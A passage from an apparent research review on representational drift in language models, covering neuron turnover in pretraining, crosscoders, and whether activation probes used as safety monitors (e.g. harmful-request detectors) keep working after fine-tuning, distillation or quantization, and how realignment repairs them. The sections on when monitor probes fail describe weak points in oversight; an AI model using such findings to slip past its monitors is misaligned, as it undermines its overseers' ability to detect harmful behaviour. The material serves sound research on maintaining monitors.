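Experiments in mice do not clearly support either the view that drift is a simple by-product of new learning or the view that it is needed to make room for new learning. In Si and Qin's networks, old representations drifted further with each new task, but Driscoll and colleagues found no clear change in the rate of drift in the parietal cortex when mice learned new cues. van der Veldt and colleagues cite a study by Elyasaf and colleagues in which exposing mice to new environments slowed the drift of their representation of a familiar one. If that result holds, learning something new can stabilise an old representation, which neither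 view would explain.

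## Do the units that carry a concept settle during pretraining?

The answer depends on which units researchers count. In a code model that Wilam followed through two trillion tokens of training, the set of neurons in the top 5% by response to a piece of Python grammar kept changing to the end, long after the model had stopped improving at the tested parts of that grammar. In another model, the small set of neurons with the largest effect on a grammatical choice kept most of its members. Features that researchers track as directions can also persist while the neurons that contribute to them change.

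### Measuring turnover in a code model

Wilam studied OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, at 35 checkpoints between 4 billion and 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training. The learning rate was constant throughout. The concepts were 169 Python constructs, such as the `for` loop and the `len` function. The neurons were the 147,456 hidden units in the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token's activity separately.

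*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) identifies the neurons that carry a programming construct by comparing two sets of programs. For the "for" loop, a generator writes 720 short programs that contain the loop and 720 in which the word "for" has another role, such as in a comment. The paper measures each neuron's activation at that word relative to how much the neuron normally varies on ordinary code. It then subtracts the second set's average from the first's, which leaves the neuron's response to the loop rather than to the word. The construct's carriers are the 7,373 neurons with the largest values, 5% of the total.

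Some turnover would appear even if the model never changed, because different programs would produce a slightly different list of carriers. Wilam therefore generated all the programs twice, keeping the basic structures but changing the names and surrounding code. At a single checkpoint, the two lists overlap by about 84%, compared with 5% for random lists, so a turnover of 16% is noise. If 46% of a construct's carriers have left by a later checkpoint, the turnover beyond the noise is 30 percentage points. The noise estimate covers only surface details, because both sets of programs use the same eight structures for each construct. But the model gets the same programs at every checkpoint, so an unlucky choice of structures would not by itself produce turnover.

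### Behaviour, reliance and membership

Wilam measured behaviour at positions where Python's grammar largely determines the next token, such as the colon after "for x in y". The programs have such positions for 16 of the 169 constructs. The model's loss at these positions, which is higher when the model gives the right token less probability, had stopped falling by 84 billion tokens, or 4% of training. After that, 20 of the 24 loss curves stayed flat and four rose. The loss on the training text as a whole kept falling, so the model was still learning other things.

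Over the same period, the model came to rely more on its current carriers. Wilam set their activations to zero and compared the resulting loss with the loss from zeroing the same number of random neurons. The median extra loss was 0.06 nats at 4 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at 2 trillion. At 0.40 nats, the model typically gives the right token about a third less probability than it does when random neurons are zeroed. These estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.70 for the last one. They also vary with how the activations are standardised, but they increase regardless of the method. Reliance grew even though the neurons' raw response weakened for 148 of the 169 constructs.

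The sets of units that carry a concept never settled. Between checkpoints 1,000 training steps apart (about 4 billion tokens), turnover beyond the noise fell from 0.54 at the start of the record to 0.19 at 84 billion tokens. Later checkpoints were 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart, and turnover beyond the noise between them fell from 0.40 to 0.30 by the end, which is still about twice the noise.

No construct settled under Wilam's corrected rule. Wilam had assumed that most would, and the written predictions were about when. An early analysis, before the correction, seemed to show twelve constructs settling, all at the same checkpoint. This was an artefact, because checkpoints near the end of training could be compared only with close neighbours, and turnover is lower over shorter gaps.

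To test whether the corrected rule could miss real settling, Wilam added artificial settling to the measured curves. The rule detected over 99% of abrupt cases at every point tested from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens, and over 99% of gradual cases up to 500 billion. It detected none of the gradual cases at 1 or 1.5 trillion. Carriers could therefore have been settling slowly near the end of training, and they might have stopped changing in a longer run.

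The developers had also trained a side branch, from 1.57 to 1.67 trillion tokens, with a falling learning rate, and turnover slowed there for all 169 constructs. Gradient noise would explain this, since smaller updates move the weights less, but the developers changed the mix of training data at the same time, so the learning rate may not be the cause. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's noise-based model also predicts that common constructs drift more slowly, but a construct's frequency was almost unrelated to its turnover.

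### Old carriers and returning neurons

Only 14% of the neurons that carried a concept at 84 billion tokens still did at the end of pretraining. Removing this old set from the final model raised the loss by a median of 0.14 nats more than a random removal, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.42. The effect was 0.28 nats weaker than that of removing the current set. Wilam concludes that whichever neurons are in the current set carry the function. The old set clearly matters less, but it may still matter somewhat, since removing it raised the loss more than a random removal did for 10 of the 14 constructs tested.

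The test also can't show whether later layers have adapted to the new carriers. In case A of the four-neuron example, the readout's weights are the same on both days. Removing neurons 1 and 3 would close the gap between the scores on day 1 but leave it unchanged later, because by then those neurons no longer distinguish left from right. The old carriers in the code model may likewise have lost their importance because their own responses changed.

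Neurons that left a carrier set often came back. After 57% of departures between neighbouring checkpoints, the neuron returned at a later checkpoint, compared with 17% for other neurons outside the set at the same time. The median absence was 10,000 steps. Over 90% of departures involved a fall larger than the noise, and these neurons returned at a similarly raised rate, so neurons fluctuating around the 5% cutoff do not explain the result.

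However, old combinations of neurons did not come back. For 167 of the 169 constructs, the carrier set at every checkpoint was most similar to the set at a neighbouring checkpoint. Wilam infers that each construct's carriers are a changing sample from a lasting pool of suitable neurons. Similarly, in the hippocampus, a former place cell was still more than twice as likely as a random cell to have a place field 30 days later.

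### What the probes show

Wilam writes that "what does not move is the readout", citing the flat loss and the accuracy of linear probes. The probes distinguished constructs from the same words in other roles with a median accuracy of 99.8–99.9% at three trained checkpoints. But Wilam fitted a separate probe at each checkpoint, so the result shows only that the information was available in linear form each time. It does not show that a probe fitted at one checkpoint would have worked at another. Rule and colleagues, whose mouse study Wilam offers as a parallel, also tested fixed and joint readouts.

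The refitted probes are not very informative about change either. Their accuracy rose from 65% in the untrained network to 99.8% at the first trained checkpoint, so it could barely rise further.

### A small, stable group of neurons

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) examined how models choose between verbs such as "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys to the cabinet". They studied Pythia-1B and ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M, each with a different random seed. The models learned to make this choice within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps.

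The team ranked neurons at the subject noun by their estimated effect on the verb, then looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that passed two tests. Replacing the group's activations with their averages had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the right verb. Replacing them with activations from the same sentence, but with the noun switched between singular and plural, had to shift that preference at least half as far as switching the noun itself did.

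In Pythia-1B, this group shrank from 555 neurons at step 2,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then grew to 31 by the end. Of the 21 neurons, 18 were still in the final group.

The attention heads changed more. They move information between positions in the text, here carrying the noun's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 carried most of this information early in training, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. Neurons that had sent their signal through one of the layer 15 heads gradually switched to the layer 13 head. In this case the neurons largely persisted while the heads that read them changed. In the smaller model, the set of the three most important heads changed in all ten runs, and the leading head changed in six.

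In one run of Pythia-410M, after a sudden spike in the training loss, none of the 12 neurons in the agreement group at step 50,000 was among the 30 in the final group, although the model's agreement performance had not suffered. A model can therefore keep a behaviour with entirely different neurons, but a disruption caused the change here, rather than gradual drift.

In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found far less stability for facts and word associations. They tested 906 examples, such as countries and their capitals, and selected the 1% of feed-forward neurons whose output most affected the probability of the right answer. In OLMo-7B, they compared the lists of selected neurons from consecutive checkpoints by dividing the number of shared neurons by the number that appeared in either list. This overlap peaked at 10.2% and fell to 4.9% by the end of training,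 when only about 9% of the neurons in one list were also in the next. Removing the top 1% still reduced the model's score by about 96%, so the model depended heavily on these neurons even though the list kept changing.

OLMoE-1B-7B, which sends each token through only 8 of the 64 subnetworks in each layer, had a much higher overlap of 44.2% by the end of training. At that point, about 61% of the neurons in one list were also in the next. A model's architecture may affect whether its neurons settle, but the two models also differed in training data and training length. As Wilam points out, earlier studies of this kind had no noise unit, so it is unclear how much of the turnover in OLMo-7B is real.

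Some of the change in which units carry a concept is probably learning rather than drift. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues tracked how OLMo-7B stores facts during pretraining and found that it first relies on general-purpose components that later specialise.

Yao and colleagues may have found more stability partly because they studied a smaller group of neurons. Their final 31 neurons are about 0.02% of the feed-forward neurons in Pythia-1B, whereas Wilam counted 5% and Wang and colleagues 1%. But Wilam's carriers changed at nearly the same relative rate when the cutoff was the top 1%, so a smaller group is not always more stable. The selection criteria also differ. Wilam chose neurons by how they respond, while the other two teams chose them by how they affect the output. Researchers would need to apply several criteria to the same model to find out which factor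 matters most.

### Neurons and directions

Change can look very different depending on whether we count neurons or follow a direction. In the example below, the numbers are four units' responses to a concept, and together they form the concept direction. The carriers are the two units with the largest responses.

| Earlier direction | Later direction | Turnover of the top two units | Turn in the direction |
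|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9) | (0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2) | 100% | 12° |
| (3, 2, 1, −1) | (2, 3, −1, 1) | 0% | 48° |

In the top row, both carriers are replaced, but the direction hardly moves. This can happen when many units respond about equally. By the cosine rule, a fixed readout along the earlier direction would keep 98% of its separation. In the bottom row, the carriers stay the same, but a fixed readout would keep only 67%.

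Wilam also compared the responses of all the neurons, not just the carriers. Between checkpoints 50,000 to 100,000 steps apart, the loss of cosine similarity beyond the noise fell from 0.49 early in training to 0.24 later, which corresponds to turns of roughly 60° and 40°. Towards the end, about half the carriers dropped out of the carrier set over such a gap, but by the cosine rule a fixed readout would have kept about three quarters of its separation. A fixed probe might well have kept working, but the rule assumes that noise is the same in every direction, and Wilam did not test such a probe.

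### Tracking features with a shared dictionary

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe a model's activity as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. If researchers train one for each checkpoint, they get separate dictionaries with no direct way to tell which features correspond. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints:

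f = ReLU(Σ E_c x_c + b)

reconstruction of x_c = D_c f + b_c

Here x_c is the activity vector that a piece of text produces at checkpoint c, and f lists the strength of each feature. The sum runs over the checkpoints, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. All checkpoints share f, but each has its own encoding weights E_c, decoding weights D_c and offset b_c. Column i of D_c is the direction of feature i at checkpoint c.

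Suppose a feature for plural nouns has a strength of 3 for the word "keys". If its direction is (2, 0) at an early checkpoint and (0, 2) at a later one, it contributes (6, 0) to the activity at first and (0, 6) later. The same words still activate the feature, so it has persisted, but a different unit now carries it. The output of a fixed probe that reads the first unit would fall from 6 to 0. The crosscoder can match the two directions because it learned a separate one for each checkpoint from the same text, which makes it more like realignment than a fixed readout.

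Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Pythia-1B, including one for its checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. They estimated how much each feature helped the model choose the right verb form. The model's accuracy on this task had levelled off by 4 billion tokens. The most important features were mainly shared between that checkpoint and the last, but many others mattered at only one of the two. For example, the last checkpoint accounted for 99% of the summed effect of a feature that detects prepositions.

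Early features often detected particular word pieces, such as "-ans", while later ones detected broader grammatical classes. In the multilingual model BLOOM, features for single languages tended to give way to features shared by several. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), which uses the same method, reports that most features begin to form around the same point in training and that more complex ones emerge later.

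Wilam's carriers showed a similar trend. OpenCoder treats an indented "for" and an unindented one as unrelated tokens. The overlap between the units that carry the loop concept for these two tokens rose from 44% of the maximum the noise allows at the first checkpoint to 59% at the last. Some of the turnover is therefore a consistent shift from the word towards its role. This shift may be slow learning that does not show up in the loss at the tested positions.

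### The model's own readout

A language model ends in a readout of its own. Its output weights contain one list, w, for each token in the vocabulary, and the token's score is w·h, where h is the final activity vector. Both change during pretraining, so between two checkpoints

change in score = w·Δh + Δw·h + Δw·Δh

If the readout were fixed, only the term w·Δh would remain. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) separated the two sources of change by applying the output weights from one checkpoint to the activity from another.

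They also fitted a crosscoder to the output weights at 32 checkpoints. In three sizes of Pythia, these weights reorganised most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. Around the same time, probes on the smallest model began to identify word categories, such as nouns for animals, from the weights alone.

Before this, a model could have information that it did not yet express. In Pythia-6.9B, probes refitted at each checkpoint identified whether the subject was singular or plural almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Applying output weights from other intermediate checkpoints to the same activity did not improve the choice of verb.

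Soon afterwards, at step 1,000, the activity in Pythia-1B gave the right verb 80% of the time with that step's output weights and 92.5% of the time with the weights from the end of training. The final activity layer must therefore have kept some of the relevant directions through almost all of pretraining. Rotating the final weights to match the early ones as closely as possible lowered accuracy to 56.6%, perhaps because a rotation that suits the whole vocabulary can disturb the few directions that matter for choosing the verb.

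To test what caused the early delay, the team trained four small models, three of which differed only in how fast the output weights learned. At the normal and fast rates, the gap between what a probe could decode and what the model expressed had closed by step 1,024, but at the slow rate it did not close until step 2,048. The final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. The team trained each model only once, so the exact timing is uncertain.

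These swaps test only the last step of the network, whereas Wilam's carriers are spread over all 24 layers. In the closest test inside a network, Dahiya and Blondin, whom Wilam cites, moved an attention head from a mature Pythia checkpoint into early ones and recovered 35–68% of the later improvement on a task that requires choosing the right name. The head's weights were adapted to activity from much later in training, so its partial success suggests that the early and late stages used partly compatible codes.

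## Does a probe trained on one version of a model work on the next?

After pretraining a language model, developers usually turn it into a chat assistant, teach it to reason at length or adapt it to a particular job. Anyone monitoring the model with a probe must then decide whether the old probe is still good enough. In four families of models, a probe for harmful requests ranked prompts about as well in the successors as in the base model. In other experiments, old probes often lost accuracy after routine fine-tuning, and researchers have not established why the results differ.

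### Harmful requests in distilled and chat models

Tsatsos provides the best evidence that a probe trained on one version of a model can work on the next. The experiment started with four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each had two successors, its developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, training the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its larger model R1.

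Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The safe prompts deliberately use alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" has an unsafe counterpart about killing a person. Tsatsos averaged one layer's activity vectors over the last eight tokens of each prompt and fitted a probe to the base model, then used the same probe to score the successors' activity without changing its weights, offset or input scaling. Test prompts always came from a type that was not in the probe's training data.

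| Base model | Successor | Turn in the direction from safe to unsafe | Old probe, base model | Old probe, successor | New probe, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
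| | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The last three columns give AUCs. The concept direction turned by 17° to 35°, but the old probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, a separate benchmark not used to train the probes, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. These results do not rule out a small loss. For one distilled model, the interval on XSTest extends down to −0.045, and the true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the eight rounds of testing shared most of their training prompts.

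A new probe trained on the successor outperformed the old probe in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. Safe and unsafe prompts had become slightly easier to separate in the successors, which offset most or all of the performance the old probe lost because its weights were outdated.

To test whether a turn of 30° to 35° is unusual, Tsatsos built 38 control directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from splitting the eight groups of prompts into two halves in every possible way. The other three were based on whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalised word after its first word, or was longer than the median. Under distillation, the safety direction turned slightly more than all 35 split directions in three families and slightly less than all of them in the fourth. The direction for prompt length turned more than the safety direction in every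 family. Distillation seems to have turned many directions by similar amounts, with no special effect on safety.

The angle did not predict the probes' performance well. By the cosine rule, the old probes should have kept 82–86% of the separation available in the distilled models, but they kept 88–98%. Part of the rotation may have been in directions that don't affect the probe's output (its null space). Tsatsos treats this result as exploratory because it rests on four models, and in the chat models the probes kept more than predicted in two families and less in the other two.

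It is also unclear how much of the surviving signal relates to harmfulness. A classifier that used only the text of the prompts had an AUC of 0.73 on XSTest, far below the base-model probes' 0.88–0.93. On OR-Bench it scored 0.64 and the probes scored 0.67–0.84, so some probes were little better than a classifier based on spelling. They may have responded partly to how alarming a prompt sounded.

### Why the threshold needs resetting

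To block requests, an operator needs a threshold as well as a good ranking. An update that raises every score equally leaves the AUC unchanged but can push safe prompts over the threshold. This is similar to the drift shared by left and right turns in the four-neuron example.

Tsatsos's experiment showed a similar pattern on OR-Bench, which includes 1,319 requests that sound harmful but are benign. At the default threshold of 0, the probes flagged 29–42% of these requests in the base models and 38–68% in the distilled models. The AUC for telling them from toxic prompts changed by only −0.015 to +0.042 under distillation. The probes therefore still ranked toxic prompts above benign ones about as well as before, but more of the benign prompts scored above 0.

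A threshold that works on one set of prompts can work poorly on another, even when the model stays the same. Tsatsos set the threshold for each base model so that its probe caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. With the same models and thresholds, the probes caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. An operator who resets a threshold after an update therefore needs prompts like those the model will receive in use.

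### What new probes reveal about post-training

Several studies from 2026 fitted separate probes to a model before and after a stage of post-training, so they test only whether the information is still present.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) examined how six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Probes two thirds of the way through the network separated the two kinds of text well in every model. Their median d′ was 1.35 for short chat messages (AUC about 0.83), 2.66 for newspaper articles (about 0.97) and 3.70 for textbook summaries (over 0.99). The models' own answers were often close to chance or below it, and post-training reduced the d′ of those answers by 0.34 on average.

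Laubrock traced where this change arose in two models that had a saved checkpoint for each stage of post-training. On the textbook summaries, the answers got worse during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example conversations. Laubrock then ran the checkpoints from before and after this stage on the same prompts and copied internal states from one to the other at selected positions. From the middle layers onward, copying the states at the positions after the text, which hold the question and the cue for the answer, transferred the change in the answers, but copying those at the text positions did not. In earlier layers, the text positions also contributed in one of the two models.

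In another task, several base models were poor at judging negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", although probes could already identify the true ones almost perfectly. Fine-tuning corrected the models' answers. In both tasks, the models' use of the information changed much more than a probe's ability to read it.

Laubrock also found that new text can hurt a probe's performance more than a model update typically does. In three models, a probe trained on the newspaper articles tended to rank human chat messages as more AI-like than AI-written ones, even though the model had not changed. The median AUC was roughly 0.37 in the two Gemma models. This can happen when properties that distinguish AI writing in newspaper articles are more common in human writing in chats.

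*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied addition in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Probes that identified whether a column had a carry were about equally accurate after supervised fine-tuning and after the later reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. But moving the model's activity along the probes' directions did not change the carry in the answer as expected. A probe may therefore keep finding information that the model does not use in that form.

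*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) found a much larger change in the direction itself after reinforcement learning. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, with a public version trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems, using the direction that separated 200 maths problems from 200 factual questions. The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.45 over the 28 layers, a turn of about 63°, and fell to 0.17 around layer 15. New probes still separated the two sets of questions with an AUC of 1.00.

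Nabi did not test the old probe on the new model. Under the cosine rule, it could still work, because the two kinds of question were so easy to separate. If d′ were 5, an old probe would have an AUC of about 0.95 after the average rotation and 0.73 after the largest. The result is also weak evidence about reasoning, since a classifier based on word frequencies had an AUC of 0.99. Nabi did not train the later model, so the two versions may differ in more than the reinforcement learning.

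Even training a model to change a probe's output does not necessarily remove the information the probe detects. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that the signal for harmful content stayed linearly readable when the researchers refitted the probe after each update.

### From autoencoder transfer to feature drift

Tsatsos recounts early results from *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane et al., 2024), which tested whether sparse autoencoders trained on a base model also work on its chat version. Kissane and colleagues replaced a layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well the model could still predict text. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base model's autoencoder preserved 98.85% of that ability, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model. For Gemma 2B, the base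 model's autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activity poorly.

Galichin and colleagues (2026) have since tested this with the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. According to Tsatsos's summary, base-model autoencoders reconstructed chat-model activity 7–8% worse. The old features remained relevant in the chat models, but their activation patterns changed, which Galichin and colleagues call feature drift. An autoencoder can therefore still describe the activity fairly well after an update, but a researcher's label for one of its features may no longer fit.

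### Old probes that fail

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found that probes often failed after fine-tuning. The probes were for four kinds of prompt and were tested on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Duan fitted each probe to the original model's activity at the last token of the prompt, then applied it unchanged after up to twelve kinds of update. With six layers and five training samples for each kind of prompt, this gave 2,520 tests.

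Some of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. After these updates, the median AUC fell by less than 0.01, and only 2% of tests showed a loss of 0.05 or more.

The other updates used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W in place and trains a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

Here B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so each correction can change a layer's output in at most 16 directions. Even so, 43% of old probes lost at least 0.05 in AUC after LoRA. When Duan trained the correction on top of a quantized model, 54% lost that much. In both cases, about 14% of probes ended below an AUC of 0.70.

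The damage also depended on what the probe was meant to detect.

| Probe target | Median AUC in the original model | Median change in AUC | Probes losing at least 0.05 | Change in share caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | −11.7 points |
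| Unsafe prompts in XSTest | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | −3.3 points |

These figures combine all the updates, including quantization. Tsatsos trained and mainly tested the probes on XSTest, which was the most stable of the four sets. The choice of prompts may therefore explain part of the difference between the two studies.

The least accurate probes lost the most, partly because an AUC close to 1 falls less for the same turn. By the cosine rule, a 30° turn lowers an AUC of 0.993 by about 0.010 and an AUC of 0.848 by about 0.035. The second loss is 3.5 times the first, but the median losses in the table differ by a factor of 17, so the personal-information probes must also have been more fragile in some other way.

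A small loss of AUC can be serious in practice. The high-stakes probes lost only 0.014 AUC, but at a threshold that allows a 1% false alarm rate, the share of target cases they caught fell by 11.7 percentage points. Real monitors often need such strict thresholds because most traffic is harmless.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports the most complete failure. In all three runs, probes fitted to a model during training fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The models were probably the paper's small networks, which have eight layers of width 256 and were trained on short templated stories. Dingeto cites Duan's results as evidence of the same drift in larger models, but probe performance there typically dropped much less.

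### Realignment without labels

In both studies, the information survived even when the probe failed. Duan refitted probes on the updated models in 42 tests and recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. But refitting needs labelled prompts, so Duan and Dingeto also tried realignment, fitting the map to the activity that the same unlabelled text produced in the old and new versions of a model. If the map multiplies the new activity x by a matrix A and adds a shift c, the old probe's score becomes

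w·(Ax + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·x + (w·c + b)

The right-hand side is an ordinary probe on the new model, with weights Aᵀw and a new offset. Realignment therefore calculates new weights without labels.

Duan tested this in 216 cases. The probe needed repair in 111 of them, and Duan counted all 111 as repaired. The criterion was lenient, since the map only had to recover half of the lost AUC or bring the probe above 0.70, but recovery was usually much better than that. For example, probes for personal information had lost 0.13–0.15 AUC and returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activity made the probes worse, so the recovery did not come merely from applying a flexible map.

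Dingeto fitted maps to about 7,000 pairs of activity vectors and restored the probes' full performance in all nine cases. Only three cases involved a later checkpoint of the same model. The other six were transfers between networks trained from different random starting points, where the uncorrected probes had performed at chance.

In three of the nine cases, Dingeto also compared simpler maps. A rotation recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so the distances between activity patterns had changed as well. Recovering nearly all of it also required stretching or shearing the activity in 16 to 64 dimensions. Only one of these three cases was a later checkpoint, so "about half" is a rough estimate for drift within a single model.

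Realignment cannot help if training has removed the information. In a separate experiment, Dingeto trained Pythia-160M with an extra objective that kept 64 chosen words easy for a linear probe to detect. With an AUC of 0.98–0.99, new probes detected whether these words had appeared in a passage. Dingeto then continued training without the extra objective. The AUC of refitted probes fell to 0.83–0.85 within 250 steps and to 0.79–0.81 by 2,000 steps, close to the 0.77–0.79 for a model never trained with the objective.

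### Probes moved between unrelated models

A successor starts from its predecessor's weights, so each unit in one has a counterpart in the other. Unrelated models lack this correspondence, and their layers may differ in width. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, tested whether a probe could still transfer from one model to another through a map. They used six models of 4 to 12 billion parameters from four families, giving 30 ordered pairs. For each pair, they fitted a rotation with the Procrustes method on 600 unlabelled sentences.

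On most tasks that depended only on the prompt, the transferred probes came close to probes trained on the target model.

| Task | Probe trained on the target model | Transferred probe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts in XSTest | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Maths problems (MATH-500) | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Truth of statements (TruthfulQA) | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Whether the model changes its answer to agree with the user | 0.78 | 0.71 |

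The last task is different because the correct label depends on the model. One model may give in to a user's opinion where another does not, so even a probe that transferred perfectly would predict the behaviour of the model it was trained on. On a subset of prompts, disagreement between the models accounted for nearly all of the drop.

The probes in the table used the difference between the two classes' average activity. On XSTest, they transferred better than logistic-regression probes, which fell to 0.91. Logistic regression can give large weights to directions in which activity varies little, and Alpman and Altun found that such directions match poorly between models.

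More flexible maps also transferred probes less well. One matched the activity for unseen sentences better than the rotation did (cosine 0.68 versus 0.60), but probes transferred with it had a lower median AUC over four tasks (0.85 versus 0.88). Alpman and Altun attribute this to directions along which activity varies little in ordinary text. Ridge regression, for example, shrank the quarter of directions with the least variance seven times as much as the quarter with the most. The top quarter held 97% of the variance in ordinary text, but about 40% of the maths probe's weight lay outside it.

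This result seems to conflict with Dingeto's finding that a rotation recovers only half of the loss. The difference may come from the amount of data relative to layer size. Dingeto had about 7,000 examples to fit a map for a layer of probably 256 units, while these models have 2,560 to 4,096 units per layer. The simple story templates may also have left fewer rare directions for a flexible map to damage. Neither study varied these conditions enough to show whether they explain the difference.

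Alpman and Altun also compared their rotation with a method from *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026). This method describes an activity vector by its angles to the activity vectors for a set of reference texts. With logistic-regression probes, the method's median AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.82 for the rotation.

A transferred probe still needs a new threshold. When Alpman and Altun set the threshold to give 5% false alarms on benign prompts from a different dataset, the transferred probes falsely flagged 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Probes trained directly on the target models flagged 27%, so most of the increase over 5% came from the change of prompts. With the threshold set on XSTest's safe prompts, the transferred probes detected 81% of unsafe prompts at about 5% false alarms, while the target models'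 own probes detected 86%.

These transfers are useful mainly when the original labelled prompts are no longer available. A new probe trained on 4 to 57 labelled examples, depending on the task, did as well as one transferred from a single model.

### What determines whether an old probe survives?

| Study | Model | Training since the probe was fitted | Uncorrected old probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsatsos | 7–32 billion parameters | Distillation or instruction tuning | AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 |
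| Tsatsos | Same four families | Reinforcement learning only | AUC changed by at most 0.002 |
| Duan | 2 and 7 billion parameters | Fine-tuning with LoRA | 43–54% lost at least 0.05 |
| Dingeto | Probably a small eight-layer network | 1,500 further training steps | Near chance |

Larger models appear more robust in this table, perhaps because random drift does less damage when a layer has more units. But fine-tuning does not change activity at random, and the studies also differed in their prompts, training and methods of reading the activity. Size alone cannot explain the difference, because LoRA often damaged probes on Duan's larger model, which was about the same size as the smallest model Tsatsos tested.

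The stage of training may matter more. Dingeto's networks were still training, while Tsatsos and Duan modified finished models. In the code model that Wilam followed, the neurons carrying a concept changed fastest early in pretraining, and more slowly on a side branch where the learning rate was falling. A model would then change more after a probe was fitted in the middle of training than after one was fitted at the end. No study has applied one fixed probe throughout pretraining and post-training to check this.

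The amount of training does not, on its own, reliably predict whether a probe will still work. Distillation on 800,000 examples barely affected the probes in Tsatsos's experiment, while LoRA, which changes the weights in a much more restricted way, damaged many of Duan's. Similar kinds of training can also have very different effects. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested models trained with reinforcement learning alone and found their activity almost identical to that of the base models, with cosines of at least 0.9998. In Nabi's small model, the concept direction turned by 63° on average after a similar kind of training.

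The training objective has some effect on how well a probe holds up, but a probe can survive training on its own subject and fail after training on something else. Duan's probes for harmful requests degraded mainly after safety training and lost only 0.017 after training on privacy. But the probes for personal information lost 0.13–0.15 after each of the three updates in the repair experiment, including those aimed at safety, and training a model to refuse unsafe requests left the XSTest probes mostly intact.

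The token positions used for the probe could also matter. Duan used the last token of a prompt in chat format, which comes after the user's text, and Laubrock found that post-training acts largely through such positions. Tsatsos averaged activity over the last eight tokens of plain text without chat format. This might explain part of the difference, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same updates.

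None of these studies isolates the cause of a probe's failure. Duan comes closest by applying different updates to the same models and testing the same probes. The probes degraded almost equally whether the LoRA correction ran as a separate add-on or was merged into the weights, so the cause was the change in weights rather than how the model ran. But quantization and fine-tuning differ in both purpose and how much they change the model, and Duan did not vary the number of training steps or the learning rate separately.

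Dingeto did isolate the cause of a different problem, the loss of information in Pythia-160M. The performance of refitted probes fell just as much when the further training used new text from the original collection as when it used a different collection, so the change of text did not cause the loss. Applying the extra objective at every tenth step preserved most of the benefit. The loss therefore came from removing that objective, although Dingeto ran each version only once.

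Researchers could run a comparable test of old probes by training several copies of one model from the same checkpoint, with different objectives but for the same number of steps. At regular intervals, they could apply the same fixed probes and fit new ones. They could then repeat the experiment with different learning rates and model sizes.

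## Do steering directions survive fine-tuning?

Many steering directions still work after fine-tuning, though often less strongly. Most of the evidence concerns refusal. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests usually rotates during further training, but how far it rotates is a poor predictor of how safely the model behaves afterwards.

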